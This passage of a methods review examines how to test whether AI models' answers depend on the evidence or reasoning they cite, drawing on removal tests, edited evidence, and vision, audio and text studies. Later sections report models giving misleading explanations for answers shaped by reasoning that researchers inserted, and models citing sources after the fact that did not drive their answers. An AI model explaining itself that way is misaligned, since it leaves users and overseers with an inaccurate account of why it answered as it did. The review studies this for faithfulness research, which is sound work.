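Deng and colleagues conclude that models without special training rely more on knowledge from training than on the evidence provided. The table doesn't support this for most of the models. Removing sentences doesn't affect what a model has memorized, so answers from memory should survive the fourth round of removal about as well as the first. On SciFact, almost none of these four models' answers survived the fourth round. That looks more like redundant evidence, with the model relying on another supporting sentence each time one was removed. On FEVER, the 32% for Llama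 and 22% for GPT-4o-mini fit memory better.

The fine-tuned model's nearly flat results are also consistent with the model answering from memory, but its training could be another cause. Deng and colleagues left out claims for which the correct verdict is "not enough information", so ordinary fine-tuning gave the model no examples of that verdict. It may have kept choosing between "support" and "refute" because it had learned only those two verdicts. However, guessing alone can't easily explain its accuracy, which was still about 86% on FEVER after the first round.

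A curve can also flatten because the test has stopped removing anything. If a model cites no sentence, or one that doesn't exist, the next round leaves the input unchanged. Deng and colleagues report that models often cited nonexistent sentences if the removals continued beyond the fourth round. It would help to report how many sentences each round removed and to run a blind test on the same claims.

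Deng and colleagues also looked for signs of memory inside the models. As they removed evidence, the untrained Llama's internal state moved towards its state when given only the claim. This is weaker evidence of memory than it would otherwise be, because removing sentences from a document also makes the input more like one without a document, whatever the model uses to answer. They acknowledge that redundant evidence makes it hard to separate reading from recall.

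They also trained models on pairs of inputs with and without the evidence, rewarding the answer "not enough information" when the evidence was missing. The trained Llama model kept less than 1% of its FEVER accuracy after the first round. Training can therefore make a model much stricter about missing evidence, although this model was trained on a task almost identical to the test.

### Many random removals

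Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, estimate which sentences of a text led a model to its response, without asking the model for citations. They delete a random selection of sentences, with each sentence equally likely to stay or go, and compute the probability p of the original response. After repeating this with many selections, they fit a linear model:

log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …

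Here vᵢ is 1 if sentence i is kept and 0 if it is removed. The weight wᵢ estimates how much that sentence contributes to the response, and b is a constant. The left side can take any value, so it suits a linear model better than a probability, which must lie between 0 and 1.

In one example, the text has 98 sentences, so removing one at a time would have taken 98 runs, but 32 random removals were enough. This works because usually only a few sentences matter, so the fitting method, LASSO, sets most of the weights to zero. In one dataset, the texts have 166 sentences on average and up to 872. Across three datasets and two models, 32 random removals identified influential sentences at least as well as single removals did.

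Random removals can also detect some redundant evidence, because they sometimes delete both copies. In the two-witness example, if all four combinations of keeping or removing each statement are equally common, the linear model gives each statement a weight of about 2.57, whereas removing one statement from the full file changes the left side of the formula by only 0.36.

The linear model doesn't fit this case well, though. It predicts a probability of 0.81 with one statement and 0.25 with neither, but the true values are 0.93 and 0.10. It adds up the effects of the statements, so it can't represent that either one is enough. In the example with 98 sentences, two sentences mattered most and their effects roughly added up, so the fit was good.

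Random removal quickly becomes less effective as the number of copies of the evidence grows. If each copy has an independent 50% chance of being removed, a test removes both of two copies in about one run in 4, and all of five copies in about one run in 32. For a street sign legible in twenty frames, it would remove all twenty in about one run in a million.

Faster versions of single removal don't solve this either. *AttriBoT* (2024) describes ways to approximate the effects of single removals with less computation, such as first using a smaller model to select which parts of the text to keep for the full calculation. But an accurate estimate of the effect of removing either witness alone will still be close to zero.

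### Removing a whole group

The direct remedy is group removal, which means removing together all the parts that carry the same information. The group is hard to find because n parts can form 2ⁿ − 1 possible sets, which is 31 for five passages, 65,535 for sixteen video frames, and about 3 × 10²⁹ for 98 sentences. Testing only pairs of the 98 sentences would take 4,753 runs and would still miss any fact stated in three sentences.

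Experimenters therefore have to guess which pieces of evidence support the same answer. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy used an object detector, which works when the evidence is a baby but not when several different objects reveal an event. Deng and colleagues faced the same problem when they prepared their training data, because annotators usually mark only enough evidence to settle a claim. Deng and colleagues asked three language models to find the supporting sentences and added those that most of the models agreed on. This can still miss a sentence that supports the claim only indirectly.

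Masking a larger group also changes more of the input, which makes it less familiar to the model. When Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy switched from masking the cited boxes to masking the entity in every frame, the masked area grew from about 4% to 8.7% of the pixels. The control's flip rate rose from 2.5% to 6.2% for one model and from 1.5% to 4.9% for the other. If the mask grows large enough, there may be no room left for a control of the same size.

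Group removal also tests a different claim from the one the experimenter began with. Blacking out the baby in every frame, including fourteen that the model never cited, tests whether the answer depends on the baby. If the answer changes, that doesn't show that the two cited frames mattered.

Almost any answer that depends on the input will change eventually if the experimenter keeps enlarging the group of removed parts. Such a search also tends to find whichever edits disrupt the model most. An experimenter who searches this way therefore needs a control that runs the same search among the uncited parts, with the same number of attempts.

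## What dependence on the evidence does not prove

A removal test can show that an answer depended on the cited evidence. The model may still have misread that evidence, or the evidence may not have been enough to justify the answer. The answer may also not have come from the written reasoning, and the model may not use similar evidence next time.

### Using the picture and getting the direction wrong

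A model that misreads a 1 on a price tag as a 7 depends on the tag, but the misreading may be an isolated mistake. Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Decodable Is Not Grounded*, describe an error that recurs across a whole class of questions. They asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B 1,047 questions from the ViewSpatial-Bench benchmark about where one object is relative to another from the camera's perspective. The model chose between two opposite directions, so guessing would score 50%. They then replaced each picture with a blank grey image of the same size.

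| Direction | Questions | Accuracy with the picture | Accuracy with a grey blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right | 518 | 82.4% | 49.4% |
| Above or below | 376 | 58.5% | 59.6% |
| Front or back | 153 | 31.4% | 45.1% |

The model used the picture to tell left from right and was usually correct. Its answers about front and back also depended on the picture, but most were wrong. On these, it did much worse than guessing, and replacing the picture with a blank made it more accurate.

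The flip rate would leave out much of this, because it counts only answers that were correct at first. The model got 48 of the 153 front-or-back questions right with the picture and 69 with the blank image, so at least 21 answers changed from wrong to right. An experimenter should count changes in both directions.

"Wrong" here means that the model's answer differed from the answer key. Liao and colleagues tested whether the wording caused the errors by asking which object was closer or farther instead, and accuracy was still only 32.7%. They suspect that the model learned a different convention for directions from the one the benchmark uses. If so, it may judge depth well. "In front" can mean nearer to the camera, or farther along the direction the camera faces. If the key used one meaning and the models used the other, better models would score lower, and the new wording wouldn't help if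 the answers were scored against the same key. The scores fit this explanation fairly well. In one family of models, accuracy on front and back fell from 38% to 31% to 28% as the models got larger, and the newest model in the study scored lowest, at 22%. Checking a few dozen pictures by hand would show whether the models or the key had the direction reversed. A removal test can't show this, because the answers depend on the picture in both cases.

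For questions about above and below, the picture made almost no difference to accuracy. To check that this wasn't specific to grey blanks, Liao and colleagues tried four other replacements: black, noise, the same picture with its patches scrambled, and a real picture from a different question about the same pair of directions. The table shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies for the two directions, so always naming the same direction scores 50%.

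| Direction | Original | Grey | Black | Noise | Scrambled | Other picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right | 82.6% | 50.7% | 49.6% | 47.4% | 54.1% | 50.7% |
| Above or below | 69.8% | 70.3% | 70.1% | 66.5% | 60.5% | 68.6% |
| Front or back | 31.6% | 46.3% | 44.2% | 42.7% | 48.9% | 45.7% |

The last column is the most convincing, because a real picture is a familiar kind of input. Liao and colleagues treat all five figures for above and below as about equal to the original, but noise lowered accuracy by 3 points and scrambling by 9. Lost evidence probably did not cause these drops, since a blank removes more evidence than scrambling does and did not lower accuracy. The scrambled pictures probably disrupted or misled the model. An experimenter who used only scrambling would have concluded that these answers depended moderately on the picture.

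A model can score 70% on questions about above and below without seeing anything. The questions themselves must contain clues. For instance, a ceiling lamp is usually above a table. Liao and colleagues attribute the score to a tendency to answer "above", but that tendency alone would give a balanced accuracy of 50%.

Examining a model's internal state also doesn't settle whether it used the picture. Liao and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts the correct direction from the model's internal state. It was right 85% of the time for left and right, 77% for front and back, and 94% for above and below, where the picture mattered least. They also strengthened the internal signal for above and below, which raised accuracy from 59% to 79%. The same change raised accuracy by 19 points when a grey blank replaced the picture, so the gain doesn't show that the model had hidden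 knowledge of the picture.

### Replacing the evidence with different evidence

A directional test is a more direct check of whether the model reads its evidence correctly. The experimenter changes the evidence and checks whether the answer changes to match. If a contract clause gives 2027 as the end date, the experimenter changes the year to 2029 and asks again. Damage to the input could easily make the model drop "2027", but it would rarely make it answer "2029". Swapping an object in a picture and moving an event within a video are tests of the same kind.

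A model can change its answer when the evidence changes and still be wrong. One that always confuses front and back will change its answer whenever two objects trade places, and be wrong both times. The test must therefore compare the new answer with the correct answer for the edited picture. Mirroring the picture is a ready-made edit for left and right because it swaps them. Liao and colleagues point out that mirroring does not swap front and back, and they found no equally clean edit that does.

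Text is easier to edit, but the edits still need a lot of checking. In *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient*, Chu, Damm and colleagues (2026) made such edits for questions that require facts from several passages. In their example, one passage says that Ada wrote a novel, another says that she was born in Paris, France, and the question asks in which country the novel's author was born. The edit changes her birthplace to Berlin, Germany, and leaves every other passage alone. The edited set of passages must support "Germany" and no other answer, and the original set must not support "Germany".

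A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote and checked the edits, producing an acceptable one for 71% of 7,276 questions. When Chu and colleagues later reapplied their criteria to 3,756 finished sets of original and edited examples, 24% of the sets failed. People then inspected a sample of 300 of the remaining sets, and the evidence edits passed in 95–99% of cases, depending on the benchmark. A few percent of the edits were still flawed, so a model that fails to follow 3% of them may not have made any mistakes.

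### Voices that contradict the words

*DEAF* (Xiong, Qi and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to sound. In some clips, a synthetic voice speaks the same sentence in several emotions. Others combine speech about one place with background noise from another, or a young man's voice with the words of a retired grandmother. The model must describe the emotion, the background or the speaker from the sound. A second language model judges whether the answer matches the sound, the misleading words, or neither.

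The table shows how often each model's answer matched the sound when the words contradicted it. The last row gives results for people who answered multiple-choice versions of 100 questions of each kind.

| Model | Emotion | Background | Speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 4.3% | 54.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.7% | 4.3% | 37.9% |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 0.4% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 14.6% | 7.9% | 66.4% |
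| Qwen2-Audio | 8.1% | 2.9% | 32.8% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 6.0% | 14.3% | 71.1% |
| SALMONN | 9.8% | 5.3% | 72.8% |
| People | 51.7% | 75.0% | 100% |

Guessing at random among the four emotions would be right 25% of the time, so the models did worse than chance. In a separate run, GPT-4o-Audio gave the emotion suggested by the words 65% of the time. When the prompt stated the correct emotion, it was right 94% of the time, which could be mistaken for skill at recognizing emotion from the audio. But when the prompt stated a wrong emotion, it repeated that emotion 95% of the time.

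People got only about half of the emotions right, so some of the clips are probably unclear. Unclear clips can't explain all of the models' errors, since people still did far better than any model. People made no errors on the speaker's age and sex, so the edits are clearly good enough for those.

Xiong and colleagues also report a sensitivity score, but its high values don't support their conclusion that the models detect the sound but don't act on it. The score compares a clip whose words and voice agree with one whose words and voice conflict, and counts how often the judge's verdict changes. Suppose a model uses only the words and answers "happy" both times. The judge marks the first answer as correct and the second as misled by the words, so the score counts a change even though the answers are identical. GPT-4o-Audio scored 94% on emotion this way, while its answers matched the voice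 in 0.4% of cases. A directional test should compare the answers themselves, not just whether they were right.

### What a directional test adds, and how it can mislead

A directional test avoids two weaknesses of removing the evidence. The edited input has a correct answer, so the experimenter doesn't have to decide how a model should respond when the evidence is missing. The edited input can also look ordinary, since a contract could as easily end in 2029 as in 2027.

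The test is much less informative with only two possible answers, because any changed answer matches the new value, whatever caused the change. With four options, a model that guesses after a disruptive edit will still be right a quarter of the time. A control can help, such as replacing one bark with another.

An incomplete edit gives the model conflicting evidence. If we change Ada's birthplace to Berlin but another passage mentions her childhood home in Paris, "France" is a reasonable answer. An image editor may also leave a blurred edge that reveals where the change was made.

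New evidence can also conflict with what the model already knows. If we edit a passage to say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, a model that still answers "Paris" may have read the passage correctly and rejected it, rather than ignored it. Tests with invented people and places avoid this problem, but they don't measure how the model treats evidence about things it knows. Similarly, in the audio clips, a model that follows the words when they conflict with the voice may still use the voice when the words are neutral.

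Passing a directional test doesn't show that the original answer depended on the original evidence. Suppose a model has learned in training that an author was born in Paris. Asked for the author's country of birth, it answers "France" with or without a passage that gives the birthplace as Paris, but switches to "Germany" when the passage is changed to say Berlin. The model passes the directional test even though its original answer didn't depend on the passage. A removal test would reveal this, so the two tests work best together.

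### Evidence that matters but isn't enough

A model can depend heavily on a part of a picture that doesn't settle the question. For example, suppose a photo shows a man stirring a covered pot, and someone asks what he is cooking. The model answers "soup" and cites the pot. If we mask the pot, the model becomes much less likely to answer "soup", even though the original photo didn't show what was in it.

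Kim, Song and Lim (2026), in *Visual Dependence Does Not Imply Answerability*, tested whether dependence helps predict whether a question can be answered. They used InstructBLIP, an older model, and 2,000 altered picture-question pairs, half of which people had marked as unanswerable. For each pair, they recorded the model's answer and its confidence, then used an object detector to find the region relevant to the question. They filled that region with the picture's average colour and measured how far the model's confidence in its original answer fell. As a control, they masked a random region of the same size.

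Masking the relevant region lowered confidence by 0.143 on average, while the control lowered it by 0.026. By the standards of a removal test, this is clear evidence of dependence. But the fall in confidence separated answerable from unanswerable questions no better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.5004. The model apparently depended on the relevant region about as much when the question couldn't be answered as when it could.

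The detector found a usable region for only 54.7% of the pairs. The others got an empty mask, which changes nothing, so the AUC of 0.5004 covers the whole procedure, including the cases where it masked nothing. But these failures probably didn't hide a strong signal. If they were equally common among answerable and unanswerable questions, and masking usually lowered confidence, an AUC of 0.70 for the masked pairs would have produced an overall AUC of about 0.56.

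Also, only 23% of the unanswerable questions were unanswerable because the picture lacked something important. Others were hard to understand, had several plausible answers or required specialist knowledge. Even for the questions with missing information, the AUC was only 0.532. Kim and colleagues tried several other signals, including the model's confidence and how well the picture matched the question, and none scored above 0.543. The result therefore doesn't show that dependence is an especially bad guide, and a newer model might do better on all of these signals.

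The sufficiency score described earlier doesn't solve this problem, because it measures whether the cited evidence is enough for the model to give its answer. If we cut away everything except the pot, the model may still answer "soup". Whether the evidence justifies that answer doesn't depend on how the model responds, so someone other than the tested model has to judge it.

Chu and colleagues show how to do this for text. Before making any edits, they had GPT-5.6 Sol choose a set of at least two supporting passages and check that this set establishes the reference answer, that all the passages together allow no other answer, and that the remaining passages don't establish the reference answer on their own. Only 32% of 23,000 questions passed this screen, which also rejected badly worded questions, and on one of the three benchmarks only 19% passed. An experimenter who assumes that a benchmark's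 marked evidence is always sufficient could often be wrong.

### Whether the answer came through the written reasoning

A model may base its answer on the reasoning it wrote or take the answer directly from the input. Removing the evidence prevents both, and even models that write no reasoning can depend on the same evidence.

We can test whether the model used its written reasoning to reach its answer by editing that reasoning and leaving the evidence unchanged. In the receipt example, we can change the first price in the model's text from 4.20 to 5.20 and let the model finish. If it answers 8.30, it used its written prices. If it answers 7.30, it may have copied the printed total or corrected our error.

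Lanham and colleagues (2023) ran early tests of this kind in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They cut a model's reasoning short or inserted a mistake, then checked whether the final answer changed. The answer depended on the reasoning far more in some tasks than in others.

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, gave three models 50 requests for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century. For each request, they inserted an instruction into the model's reasoning to leave out an item that the model nearly always named. One instruction was to avoid Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name. In a more extreme version, the reason was that he is human and the writer hates humans.

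The insertion cut the share of lists containing the expected item from over 99% to 7–14% for two Qwen models, and to 26% or 44% for DeepSeek-R1, depending on the version. When asked why they had left the item out, the models mentioned the extreme reason in only 1–18% of replies. They usually gave another explanation, such as wanting to cover a range of fields. So asking a model whether it followed its reasoning can't replace testing this by editing the reasoning.

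These results show that text in the reasoning can change an answer, but not that a model's own reasoning normally determines it, because an order to leave out Einstein is much more direct than an ordinary reasoning step. The requests also had no single correct answer and involved no cited evidence.

To test reasoning about evidence, Chu and colleagues kept the passages that say Ada was born in Paris but gave the model reasoning that said Berlin. They then compared the probabilities the model gave to "Germany" and "France". They counted a pair as a success only if the model preferred "Germany" after the edited reasoning and "France" after the original. They report that untrained models succeeded in about 75% of pairs, so the written reasoning usually outweighed the passages when the two disagreed.

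Following the reasoning isn't always desirable, though. After training with a method that rewards answers for matching the reasoning, the models succeeded on every pair, which meant they preferred "Germany" every time even though the passages supported "France". An error in a written step would probably carry through to the answer in the same way.

Sometimes reading the output is enough to show that a model's answer doesn't follow from its reasoning. One model was asked whether the director of *Please Give* or the director of *Moonstruck* was born first. It correctly found that the director of *Moonstruck* was born in 1926 and the other in 1960, and wrote that the *Moonstruck* director was born earlier, but it answered "Please Give". In 69 of 2,598 responses, every step was supported and the steps established the right answer, but the model gave a different one. When the answer does match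 the steps, reading the output can't show that the model used them to reach it.

### Citations added after the answer was settled

A model may also arrive at an answer first and then find a source to cite for it. Wallat and colleagues (2024) call this post-rationalization in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. They studied systems that answer from retrieved documents and reported that up to 57% of the citations were unfaithful, meaning they didn't reflect what the model had relied on.

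A removal test can detect the simplest kind of post-rationalization, in which the model knows the answer from training and cites a passage that happens to agree. Removing the passage won't change the answer. But the test can't detect post-rationalization when the model did use the evidence. Suppose a model settles on pneumonia as soon as it processes the shadow on an X-ray, and then writes three steps about the shadow's edges, density and position. Blacking out the shadow changes the diagnosis, so the citation passes the test, even if the three steps had no effect on the answer.

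If the model writes its answer before the citation, the citation can't have influenced the answer, because each token depends only on what comes before it. But a citation that comes first may also have had no influence. To test this, an experimenter can make the model answer immediately, before it writes any steps or citations. If it nearly always gives the same answer as it did with them, the steps and citations probably contributed little. The evidence may still have been essential, since it was in the input both times.

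### The same kind of evidence in other cases

A model that depends on evidence in one set of questions may not use similar evidence in another. Liao and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on What'sUp, which has simple pictures of objects on or near furniture, and 3DSRBench, which has more complex real scenes. The table shows the model's balanced accuracy with the right picture and with a picture from another question.

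| Question | Benchmark | Right picture | Other picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above or below | ViewSpatial-Bench | 69.8% | 68.6% |
| On or under | What'sUp | 99.5% | 47.6% |
| Which is higher | 3DSRBench | 56.1% | 54.1% |
| Front or back | ViewSpatial-Bench | 31.6% | 45.7% |
| In front or behind | What'sUp | 99.5% | 48.5% |
| Which is closer | 3DSRBench | 72.8% | 49.4% |

Someone who tested the model only on What'sUp would conclude that it uses pictures to judge vertical position and almost never makes a mistake. On the other two benchmarks, the picture hardly changed its accuracy on vertical position. The questions all ask which of two things is higher, but those in What'sUp involve simple contact between objects, while the others involve positions in a whole scene.

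A change in the prompt can have a similar effect. SALMONN correctly described the speaker's age or sex in 73% of the clips where the words contradicted the voice. When the words agreed with the voice but the prompt described the speaker wrongly, it was right only 7% of the time. Audio Flamingo 3's accuracy fell from 66% to 8%. The voices were equally clear in both tests, but one misleading sentence in the prompt was usually enough to override them.

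To predict how a model will behave in use, the experimenter therefore has to test it on the kinds of inputs and prompts it will receive. An X-ray model that depends on the shadow in films from one hospital must be tested again on films from another, with the notes that doctors there normally attach. Those notes may already suggest a diagnosis, and the model may rely on them instead of the film.
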